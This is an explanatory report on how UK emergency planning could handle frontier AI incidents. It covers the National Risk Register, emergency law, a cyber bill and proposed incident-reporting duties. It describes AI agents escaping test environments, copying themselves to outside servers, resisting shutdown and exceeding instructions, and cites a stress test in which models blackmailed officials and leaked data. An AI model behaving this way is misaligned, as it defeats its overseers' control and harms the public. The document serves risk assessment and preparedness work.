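# Planning for frontier AI emergencies in the UK: risk registers, incident reporting and emergency powers

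## How the UK plans for emergencies, and what an AI emergency would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little human help. A frontier AI emergency would be a serious event in which such a system fails or people misuse it, and the government has to respond quickly. For now, the UK would respond with its general system for civil emergencies, which officials designed with floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks in mind. Since 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and several other groups have pressed ministers to bring AI into that system. They want AI emergencies in the national risk assessment, a legal duty to report AI incidents, and powers that ministers could use in a crisis. By December 2026, ministers had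 refused a power to shut down AI systems but had proposed powers over AI incidents in essential services.

### Risk registers and emergency law

Emergency planning in the UK starts with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal, classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, which emergency planners and businesses use. It covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact. Planners use the scenario to decide how large an event to prepare for, such as how many casualties or days without power. Each risk also has a lead government department responsible for planning and response, such as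 the Department of Health and Social Care for a pandemic. Officials assess chronic risks, which are continuous, long-term challenges, in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, so the way the government plans for AI depends on which document covers it.

The UK's general emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 1 covers local planning, and the Cabinet Office's consultation document *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes how it works. Category 1 responders, such as the police, fire and ambulance services, must assess the risks in their area and plan for them. Category 2 responders, such as utility companies and transport operators, need only co-operate and share information. AI developers are in neither category. In England and Wales, responders in both categories work together in Local Resilience Forums, which keep a register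 of local risks and write joint plans. A forum is a partnership, not a legal body, and cannot give its members orders.

Part 2 of the Act lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without Parliament's prior approval. Ministers may use this power only as a last resort, and only if they meet the "triple lock": there must be an emergency, the regulations must be necessary and urgent, and they must be proportionate.

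Parliament defined an emergency mainly by its consequences. It is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or to the environment, or else war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare has a fixed list of meanings:

- loss of life, illness or injury;
- homelessness or damage to property;
- disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel;
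- disruption to communications, transport or health services.

The list covers these harms whatever their cause, so an AI system that cut off a region's electricity would qualify as readily as a storm that did the same. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone is a harder case. Officials would have to show that it threatened one of the listed harms, and they could not rely on the wording on national security unless the event also amounted to war or terrorism.

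Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They prefer laws that Parliament wrote for the kind of emergency at hand. For the lockdowns in England they relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and in March 2020 Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week to provide further powers. The Energy Act 1976 gives ministers control over fuel in a shortage. Such laws provide specific powers that officials know how to use, and when one of them is sufficient, it is hard to argue that emergency regulations are necessary. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, the UK had no AI-specific legislation, and regulators applied existing law to AI depending on where people used it. If an AI system caused a fuel shortage, ministers could use the energy legislation to ration fuel, but they would have no comparable statute for dealing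 with the AI system itself.

### What could cause an AI emergency

People could cause an AI emergency by misusing a model. For example, a criminal group might use AI agents to look for flaws in hospital software, then lock staff out of patient records at many hospitals at once. AI is already good at finding software flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported that two government pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Officials ran those searches to repair the flaws, but an attacker with similar tools could look for the same ones.

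An AI malfunction could disrupt an essential service without any attacker. For example, an AI agent balancing supply and demand on an electricity network could misread a faulty sensor and disconnect a city in winter. Engineers could return to manual control if they noticed in time and still had staff who knew how. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), which predates the current generation of agents, urged the government to draw "red lines" around parts of critical infrastructure where operators should not use autonomous agents. It named power supply and the nuclear deterrent as functions that humans should continue to control.

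Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. That last condition separates it from an ordinary malfunction. For example, an agent might copy itself onto outside servers during a long task and keep working after its developer has tried to switch it off.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which the House of Lords Library summarises, distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop overseeing the system properly. This may happen because its decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, because staff trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can supervise. In the active form, the system itself undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts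 with what people intended. Passive loss of control is hard to plan for as an emergency because it may have no clear beginning for anyone to respond to.

Some evidence for misalignment comes from stress tests. In one experiment cited by the House of Lords Library, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company, and some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The researchers deliberately put the models under strain, so the result is better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would in ordinary use.

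### How likely is loss of control?

Experts disagree, and the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how quickly AI systems will gain the abilities needed to undermine human control, or whether they would use them. According to the House of Lords Library, experts agreed at the start of 2026 that existing systems could not undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report* had nonetheless found rudimentary versions of some of the necessary abilities. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the government body that tests advanced models, reported that some of these abilities were improving.

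Official statements had become stronger by the autumn. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the risk of serious incidents in which they exceed their instructions was growing. People may still be able to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions, so his statement is consistent with both sides of the older argument.

Experts also disagree about how bad the consequences would be. These would depend on what the system was trying to do and what it could access. Some experts argue that an AI that gained control of weapons or financial systems could threaten human existence, while others think such fears are overdone. Emergency planners can start work before this is settled, since they routinely prepare for events they think improbable. But they need a scenario and a rough estimate of its likelihood, and experts have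 not agreed on either.

In his annual update on threats to the country on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke of possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was on the whole a tech optimist and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". AI might never "mean" to do harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He expected MI5, AISI and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to be thinking already about what defending the country might require. He did not estimate how likely the risks were. The warning was still useful to those who wanted the government to do more, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted it in the question he tabled for the Lords debate of January 2026.

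### Who makes the proposals

CLTR, an independent think tank on extreme risks, is the main author of the proposals for AI emergencies. It worked on the 2023 paper by Janjeva and colleagues with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, a US research organisation. In July 2025 it published a study, commissioned by the British government, of how to prepare for loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research organisation that argues for a comprehensive legal framework for AI. ControlAI is a campaigning nonprofit supported by more than 100 parliamentarians.

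These bodies have different aims. ControlAI seeks a ban on developing superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that could outcompete humans at every cognitive task. CLTR is more concerned with whether the government could cope if something went wrong, and much of what it asks for would make sense even to a minister who thought a ban unnecessary or unworkable.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

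Ministers have mostly answered these groups through a bill they introduced for another purpose, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. According to the long title published by UK Parliament, the Bill concerns the security and resilience of the computer networks and systems that essential activities rely on. It amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), the UK's cross-sector cyber security rules for essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water.

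The Bill would bring more organisations under those rules. At the Lords second reading, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government listed the main additions. Data centres above certain thresholds would count as essential services. The rules would also cover large and medium managed service providers, which supply services such as remote IT support, because their deep access to customers' systems makes them an attractive route for attackers. Large load controllers, which manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances, would be covered too.

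Data centres are the most important addition for AI, because frontier models run in them. But the government's stated reason for including them was the security of what they hold, from NHS patient records to financial systems, not the behaviour of AI models. The Bill, as ministers introduced it, would cover a company that develops frontier models only if the company also ran one of the listed services.

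The Bill would require the organisations it covers to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. The reports would go to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. Organisations would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted any service. Ministers would be able to give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds.

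Ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament lists its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, on 6 January 2026, and detailed scrutiny in committee in February. The Bill carried over into a new parliamentary session in May. MPs completed its report stage, when the whole House can propose changes, on 16 June and sent it to the Lords the same day. Peers held their second reading on 14 July and began their committee stage on 1 September. While the Bill was still in the Lords, Narayan announced that the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control.

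The Lords sent the Bill back with amendments, which the Commons considered on 24 November. MPs rejected at least one of them, Lords Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The two Houses must agree on a single text before a bill can become law, and Business Quarter reported that peers would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. In early December 2026, the Bill was in its final stages but was not yet law.

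Whatever text Parliament settles on, an emergency system needs the same three things for AI as for a flood. The government must have planned for the risk, with a scenario to work from and a department in charge. It must hear of the event early enough to respond, even if the company concerned would rather keep quiet. Ministers must then have the legal power and the practical means to act.

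## How the National Risk Register treats AI, and the case for listing AI as an acute risk

The National Risk Register has mentioned AI as a chronic risk since 2023. AI therefore has no worst-case scenario, likelihood score or place on the chart that planners use to compare emergencies. Whether it should be listed as an acute risk instead depends partly on how officials assess risks.

### How a risk enters the register

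Officials identify candidate risks for the NSRA, the classified assessment behind the register, by consulting experts in UK departments, the devolved governments, industry and universities. A department or other public body then takes ownership of each risk and must assess it, as the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. Until one of these bodies takes on a new kind of hazard, nobody is responsible for assessing it.

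The owner works with experts to write the reasonable worst-case scenario, which has to be specific enough for other people to plan against. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the examples of a pandemic in which half the population falls ill and a two-week river flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Neither scenario is a prediction, but a hospital manager can use the pandemic one to estimate how many staff would be off sick and whether the wards could stay open.

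According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), experts from industry, charities, universities and government then check the owner's work. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and help to sort out inconsistent impact scores. The government used 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment that it finished in autumn 2022.

For likelihood, the owner estimates the chance that the worst-case scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats can change much more quickly. For accidents and natural hazards, departments rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets. In both cases,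 officials convert the resulting percentage into a score from 1 to 5.

For impact, officials consider seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries and evacuations;
- essential services;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders;
- public behaviour, including outrage;
- international relations and order.

They score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the results into an overall score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The table gives the likelihood bands and the government's sample thresholds for deaths, casualties and cost.

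| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every risk in the register is fairly unlikely. Each band covers likelihoods about five times higher than the band below it, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five will be at most one band out. Owners also give each score a confidence rating, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point.

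The register can include very improbable hazards. In the 2025 edition, officials put an aviation collision in the lowest likelihood band but included it because of the damage it would do. A hazard without a national impact does not qualify. An escaped AI system that had not yet hurt anyone would therefore be hard to fit into the register, as it is under the Civil Contingencies Act. It would score close to zero on most of the seven dimensions, so a usable scenario would have to describe the harm that followed.

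Timing is now less of an obstacle to listing AI as an acute risk. The 2025 register, published on 16 January 2025, was the first edition produced under what the UK government calls a dynamic process. Officials can reassess a risk or add a new one to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) when the evidence changes, without waiting for the next full assessment.

### AI in the register from 2023 to 2026

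Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in the August 2023 edition, and that ministers were accused of not knowing how to respond to the dangers. The *National Risk Register 2023* covered chronic risks in a short section of its chapter on method, separately from the scored entries. Officials had stopped assessing chronic risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and were setting up a separate process for them.

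The January 2025 register covered 89 acute risks and again classed AI as a chronic risk. The UK government acknowledged in the register that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". But its two examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly, neither of which would call for an emergency team.

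Six months later, on 8 July 2025, the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which includes a full entry on AI. The government described it as its first assessment specifically of medium- to long-term risks. It covers 26 of them, from climate change to skills shortages. Officials did not score the likelihood of these risks because they thought conventional probability estimates worked less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. Instead, they used workshops and scenarios to explore how each risk might develop and which other risks it might affect.

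The AI entry concentrated on frontier AI. It warned that progress could outpace safety measures, and that the computing power used to train models was doubling every three to four months. Most of the entry concerned misuse and gradual social harm. Criminals could use AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material, and hostile actors could poison the data that models learn from. Biased systems could make unfair decisions, and automation could disrupt whole industries and shrink the tax base. The entry also warned of a longer-term risk of an AI arms race that would make international agreement harder.

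The entry also has a diagram linking AI to other risks, which is its most important part for emergency planning. Two of the links are to acute risks, namely cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. AI could make cyber attacks more sophisticated, and frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon. Both risks require a human attacker. The entry does not name loss of control or describe any emergency that an AI system causes without anyone intending it.

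The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July 2026. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, or 95 in all. The guide published with it names seven additions:

- digital resilience failure, which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024;
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure;
- disruption to data infrastructure;
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure;
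- interference in the democratic process;
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the National Gas Transmission Network.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also gives the total as seven, but it mentions a cyber attack on police systems rather than the criminal justice system. The two descriptions probably refer to the same entry, since the guide's list would otherwise come to eight.

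None of the seven is an AI loss-of-control scenario, and the guide still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. Officials noted that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and bring them within reach of less skilled attackers, and they promised to keep monitoring how AI affected the risks already listed. So AI influenced the 2026 register mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse.

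To make sure this happens, the guide requires the owner of an acute risk to produce evidence, at every update of the NSRA and the register, of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in that event, interact with it and aggravate it. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, had described a similar but looser practice the year before, when answering a question about climate tipping points. He told Parliament that reviews of acute risks considered longer-term trends that could change their likelihood or impact (Jarvis, 2025, *Climate Change*).

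The rule is useful, but it applies only to events that already have an entry. The department responsible for the water entry, for example, now has to consider whether AI could help an unskilled attacker get into a pumping station's control system, and adjust its scores if so. But the owner of an entry about cyber attacks would have no particular reason to consider whether an AI agent might shut down the pumps while pursuing an unrelated task, with no attacker involved.

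### The case for an acute entry

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the government whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied on 25 February, in *Artificial Intelligence*, without saying whether it would. He said that the government kept all the risks in the register under review, that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

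That last point weakens the government's position more than it helps. If DSIT has written loss-of-control scenarios, nobody can argue that they are impossible to write. The remaining question is who gets to plan with them. The NSRA goes to local resilience forums, and the public register is for businesses, charities and the operators of essential services. Jarvis did not suggest that any of these groups used DSIT's register.

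The classified NSRA could contain a loss-of-control scenario that the public register omits. The public register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects, and officials merge other sensitive risks into groups with averaged scores. However, Jarvis was willing to confirm that DSIT had such scenarios, and he made no similar claim about the NSRA.

Mohamed's question is part of a wider complaint about preparedness. The 2023 paper by Janjeva and colleagues found that the UK was not resilient enough to AI risk, according to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023). The paper sorted risks by whether they arise during design, training and testing, in the first period of use, or in longer-term use. The earliest stage is hard for the register to handle because an agent that escapes during testing may cause trouble before any hospital or power company has bought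 it, so the departments responsible for those services have no obvious reason to include it in their scenarios.

Such escapes have already happened on a small scale. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee also identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, but the register was not among them. The closest was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and most of the others concerned legal duties and powers over developers. Listing AI as an acute risk would be a modest change by comparison, and ministers could make it without legislation.

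The best argument for listing AI as an acute risk comes from how the government treats other chronic risks. It assesses long-term trends, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and related sudden events, such as heatwaves, wildfires, floods and outbreaks of infectious disease, in the National Risk Register. It already divides AI misuse this way, with the resulting cyber attack in the register. Loss of control is not in the register, and the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis does not discuss it either. Calling AI a chronic risk is therefore no reason to refuse an acute entry for a particular kind of AI emergency.

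Ministers have also begun to speak of loss of control as a pressing matter. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. It would be odd for a government with this view to consider loss of control too remote for a register that includes volcanic eruptions.

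### Malicious or accidental?

Suppose DSIT proposed this scenario. A company leaves an AI agent running over a weekend to test the defences of its own network. The agent gets out of the test environment, finds login details for a firm that maintains software for several water companies, and copies itself to rented servers to finish the job. By Sunday evening, control-room staff in two regions can no longer monitor or operate their pumps.

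Suppose also that experts put the chance of this at 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.995², or just under 1.0%, over two years (band 2) and 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, over five years (band 3). The scenario would therefore score 2 for likelihood if officials classed it as malicious and 3 if they classed it as an accident, even though its annual chance would be the same. Any hazard with an annual chance between about 0.2% and 0.5% would change bands in this way.

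So officials would have to decide which it was, and real cases show why that is difficult. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 7 September, described several incidents from the previous summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules about how to do it, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent then took consequential actions that its operators had not intended.

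The register defines malicious threats as the work of people who seek to do harm, and nobody in these incidents did. This suggests assessing such risks over the five-year period used for accidents. But an agent that breaks into a network behaves much like a human intruder. It looks for weak points and tries another route when one fails, and its success depends on its skill and the quality of the defences. The method for malicious risks suits these cases in that it takes account of capability and vulnerability. However, it also requires an estimate of intent, and it is unclear what officials would enter for an agent that was only trying to finish its work.

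The speed of change makes the choice harder still. Officials use a two-year period for malicious risks because those threats change quickly, and AI agents are changing quickly too. Narayan cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If the chance of the imagined incident started at 0.5% and doubled every year, it would reach about 1.5% over two years (band 3) and 15% over five (band 4). The chance of an accident need not double when agents' capabilities do, but the example shows that an assumption about growth can change the score as much as the choice between malicious and accidental.

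None of this should keep the scenario out of the register. Officials already write separate entries when one kind of event can have different causes. The register covers cyber attacks on electricity infrastructure separately from a failure of the national transmission system, and the 2026 edition has one entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and another for disruption to it. Officials could do the same for AI, with one scenario in which criminals direct the agents and another in which nobody does.

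### Can anyone estimate the likelihood?

A more serious objection is that any likelihood score would be guesswork. No country has had a major loss-of-control emergency, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Rough (2026) also points out in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that experts disagree about what the risks from AI are as well as how likely they are.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Even assuming that people took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks, the experts put five of them above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks.

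Officials could not copy these figures into the register, because an entry needs the probability of one written scenario over two or five years, and the survey covered broad categories. Two of the five categories with the highest figures, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, would mostly develop slowly and so belong with the chronic risks. But the survey shows that experts are willing to give numerical estimates, so officials could ask them about the weekend agent.

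The government also scores other risks on thin evidence. Officials gave "Disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, a likelihood of 5–25%. They gave the digital outage added in 2026 a likelihood of 1% to over 25% and an impact of moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That likelihood range covers three of the five bands. If it is acceptable for a digital outage, a similarly wide range for an AI incident would not break any rule.

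The comparison with disease X is imperfect because pandemics have a long history. Officials know roughly how often new diseases spread around the world, even if they cannot name the next one. Loss of control has no such history, which makes it hard to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, even with a wide range. Such a scenario excludes highly unlikely extremes, so its author needs some sense of probability before deciding how bad to make it. People who think an AI might threaten human survival would want a far more drastic scenario than people who expect a few days of disruption, and neither group could show that the other's scenario was unreasonable.

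The practical approach is to start with a scenario close to events that have already happened. The weekend agent scenario combines things that agents have done, such as leaving a test environment and entering somebody else's systems, with a consequence already in the register. Experts could usefully debate it, and officials could revise it as agents improved. A scenario of that scale would not satisfy people whose main fear is extinction, but it would give planners something to practise with, which they need whatever the true probability is.

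### Do existing entries already cover it?

A sceptical official might accept all this and still see no need for a new entry, because the register already covers the consequences. The 2026 additions strengthen this argument. In the water entry, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, an attacker puts destructive malware into a water company's control systems and the company can no longer monitor or control them, with recovery possibly taking several months. In the data infrastructure entry, a sophisticated attack hits one or more data centres that house equipment for many customers, and restoring the information could take years. Officials rated both attacks moderate in impact and 5–25% likely. The digital outage would shut down communications, emergency services, transport and banking, and it scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact on the guide's matrix.

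For anyone dealing with the effects, an AI incident would look much like one of these. A town without running water needs tankers and bottled water whether a criminal, a bad software update or an AI agent stopped the pumps. A local resilience forum that had prepared properly for the water entry would already have done much of the work needed to cope with the weekend agent.

A plan for restoring a water company's systems might not cover how to stop an AI agent that keeps disrupting them. The fault behind an IT outage does not change while engineers look for it. A human attacker may adapt, but the police and intelligence agencies know how to investigate people, and the attacker may want money or fear arrest. An AI agent could respond to each repair at machine speed and run in many places at once, and negotiation and the threat of prison would not stop it. The people best able to explain its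 behaviour might work for a developer in California. Responders would have to identify the model, reach the right staff at that company, perhaps in the middle of the night, have the agent's access withdrawn, and check that no copies were still running.

This difference carries some weight under the register's rules, because officials add a further scenario for a risk when it would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". The government has come close to conceding that AI incidents meet the second condition. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, a major incident involving AI agents could move "quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to respond to, and dealing with one would take new expertise and capabilities. The announcement did not mention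 the register. But if an AI incident needs capabilities the government does not yet have, it is hard to see how the planning for it could be the same as for a cyber attack or an outage.

Officials also give a broader version of the same reply, that the register was never meant to list every danger. Because no assessment can foresee everything, they plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and maintain stockpiles and expert teams that would be useful whatever the cause. This approach is sensible, and it would protect people in an AI emergency that nobody had imagined.

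Experience with pandemics suggests that planning around one familiar scenario has limits. In editions before 2023, officials based the pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases spread by breathing. Since Covid-19, they have changed the method so that they can use several varied scenarios instead of one. The parallel with AI is close, because a cyber attack is the nearest familiar event to a loss of control, and planners who prepare only for a cyber attack may find out too late which of their assumptions were wrong.

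Instead of giving AI a full entry, officials could add an AI agent as a variation on the digital resilience failure scenario. They already record variations for wildfires and volcanic eruptions. This would be quicker and would spare planners another document, but it would make AI a minor part of another risk, and no department would have to reassess it at each update. Given how fast agents are changing, that regular reassessment may be the most valuable part of a full entry.

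An entry would also reach people whom DSIT's register may not. Forums use the NSRA when they write registers of local risks. The guide to the 2026 edition gives examples of their current priorities, including digital resilience in Nottinghamshire and the cyber security of local services in Gloucestershire, but none of the examples mentions AI. Businesses would be harder to reach. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reported that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers when they look for future threats. BCI is a professional body for people who plan how organisations keep running in a crisis, so the proportion among firms in general may well be lower.

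An entry also does not guarantee a good plan. Severe space weather, such as a solar storm that damages power grids and satellites, is listed as an acute risk, and officials rate it as significant. Yet in March 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond to it. The NAO's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) reported that officials could not tell whether sectors would use plans made for space weather or general ones, and that they had done little to test either kind in exercises. If the government does not fully understand how sectors would respond to a risk it has formally assessed, it can hardly be confident that general plans would be enough for an AI emergency, which it has not formally assessed.

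## Proposals for a duty to report AI incidents

The government can follow a plan for an AI emergency only if it learns of the emergency in time. As of early December 2026, no UK law specifically required frontier AI developers to tell the government when one of their models caused serious harm or nearly did. Several groups have proposed such a duty, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen a related duty for essential services. The proposals differ most over what counts as an incident.

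### How incident reporting works

A reporting system has a trigger, which describes the events that people must report, and rules on who must report them, to whom and how quickly. Whoever receives a report can then investigate the cause and share the lessons with others who might have the same problem.

Proposals for a duty to report AI incidents are usually modelled on aviation. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes the American system. If an engine fails and debris escapes other than through the exhaust, for example, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, even if the aircraft lands safely. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, can then change the safety rules for all of them.

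Incident reports are more useful when they are collected in one place. A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug often cannot tell whether the drug was to blame. A regulator that receives similar reports from fifty hospitals is much more likely to see the pattern. The same applies to AI, because many organisations use the same model, and a fault that appears in one hospital or power company may be present in the others.

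These systems also collect near misses. In 2024, as Ortega notes, the operator of an American nuclear plant had to report that a containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Regulators want such reports so that they can correct a weakness before it contributes to a disaster.

The comparison between aviation and AI has limits. Most pilots would recognise an engine failure and know which authority to call, but an AI agent's mistake may look like an ordinary software fault or the work of a human intruder, and the UK has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI to receive the report.

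### What CLTR asked for

The 2023 paper by Janjeva and colleagues had already called for a system of reporting between AI developers and regulators. CLTR developed the idea in June 2024, when Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some regulators would collect reports in their own sectors, but these were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from frontier AI. The paper identified four kinds of incident that DSIT might not see:

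- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, including bias and misaligned agents;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits;
- misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

Only some of these would be emergencies. A faulty benefits system can greatly harm the people it affects, but does not usually call for a crisis team. Shaffer Shane wanted one system through which officials would learn how AI was going wrong in practice and adjust regulation, co-ordinate the response to major incidents, and look for early signs of larger harms. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* quotes Shaffer Shane telling the Guardian that the lack of such a system was leaving the government "blind" to incidents.

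The paper's best-known figure is that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. This is good evidence that AI systems fail often enough to be worth studying, but much weaker evidence about emergencies. A count of news reports does not show how serious the incidents were, how many involved frontier models or how many took place in the UK. It also cannot show whether AI became more or less safe, because both the use of AI and journalists' interest in it grew enormously over the decade. And it omits incidents that companies did not disclose, which are the main thing a legal duty to report would reveal.

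CLTR made three modest recommendations. It said the government should first create a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. The government should also ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Finally, DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. Ministers could have adopted all three recommendations without legislation, but none would have required developers to report anything.

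CLTR later went further and called for a legal duty to report serious AI incidents. It did so in a report on the UK's preparedness for AI security incidents, published on 25 September 2025 and summarised by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR warned of a growing risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors. Limiting the duty to serious incidents would spare firms a great deal of paperwork and help officials notice the reports that mattered. But some of the most useful warnings do not look serious when they happen, and without them officials would have little notice of the first disaster.

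RAND Europe also considered mandatory reporting in its wider study of loss of control, while the Ada Lovelace Institute considers it among the duties developers should have under a comprehensive AI law. A duty confined to loss of control would be narrow and easier to justify to firms, but somebody would have to recognise a loss of control before reporting it. General duties on developers would cover more incidents, but Parliament would have to pass a much larger law.

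### Apollo Research's definition of an incident

In 2025, Ortega of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive their evaluators, proposed a more detailed system. It is designed for the United States and borrows from American rules on aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, but most of it could work in the UK. It covers only extreme threats to national security, such as large cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

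Before releasing a frontier model to the public, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. For example, the developer might claim that the model could not help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and support this with a study in which novices did no better with the model than without it. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in the case. If the developer later found that the model had helped a novice attack an electricity substation, the claim would look false and the developer would have to report the event.

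The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to notify a government agency. Ortega acknowledges that firms may not understand an incident fully in that time, so the first report would need only a brief account of what had happened, its effects and what the firm had done about it. The agency would co-ordinate any emergency response. Afterwards it could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and order all relevant developers, not only the one involved, to improve their safeguards.

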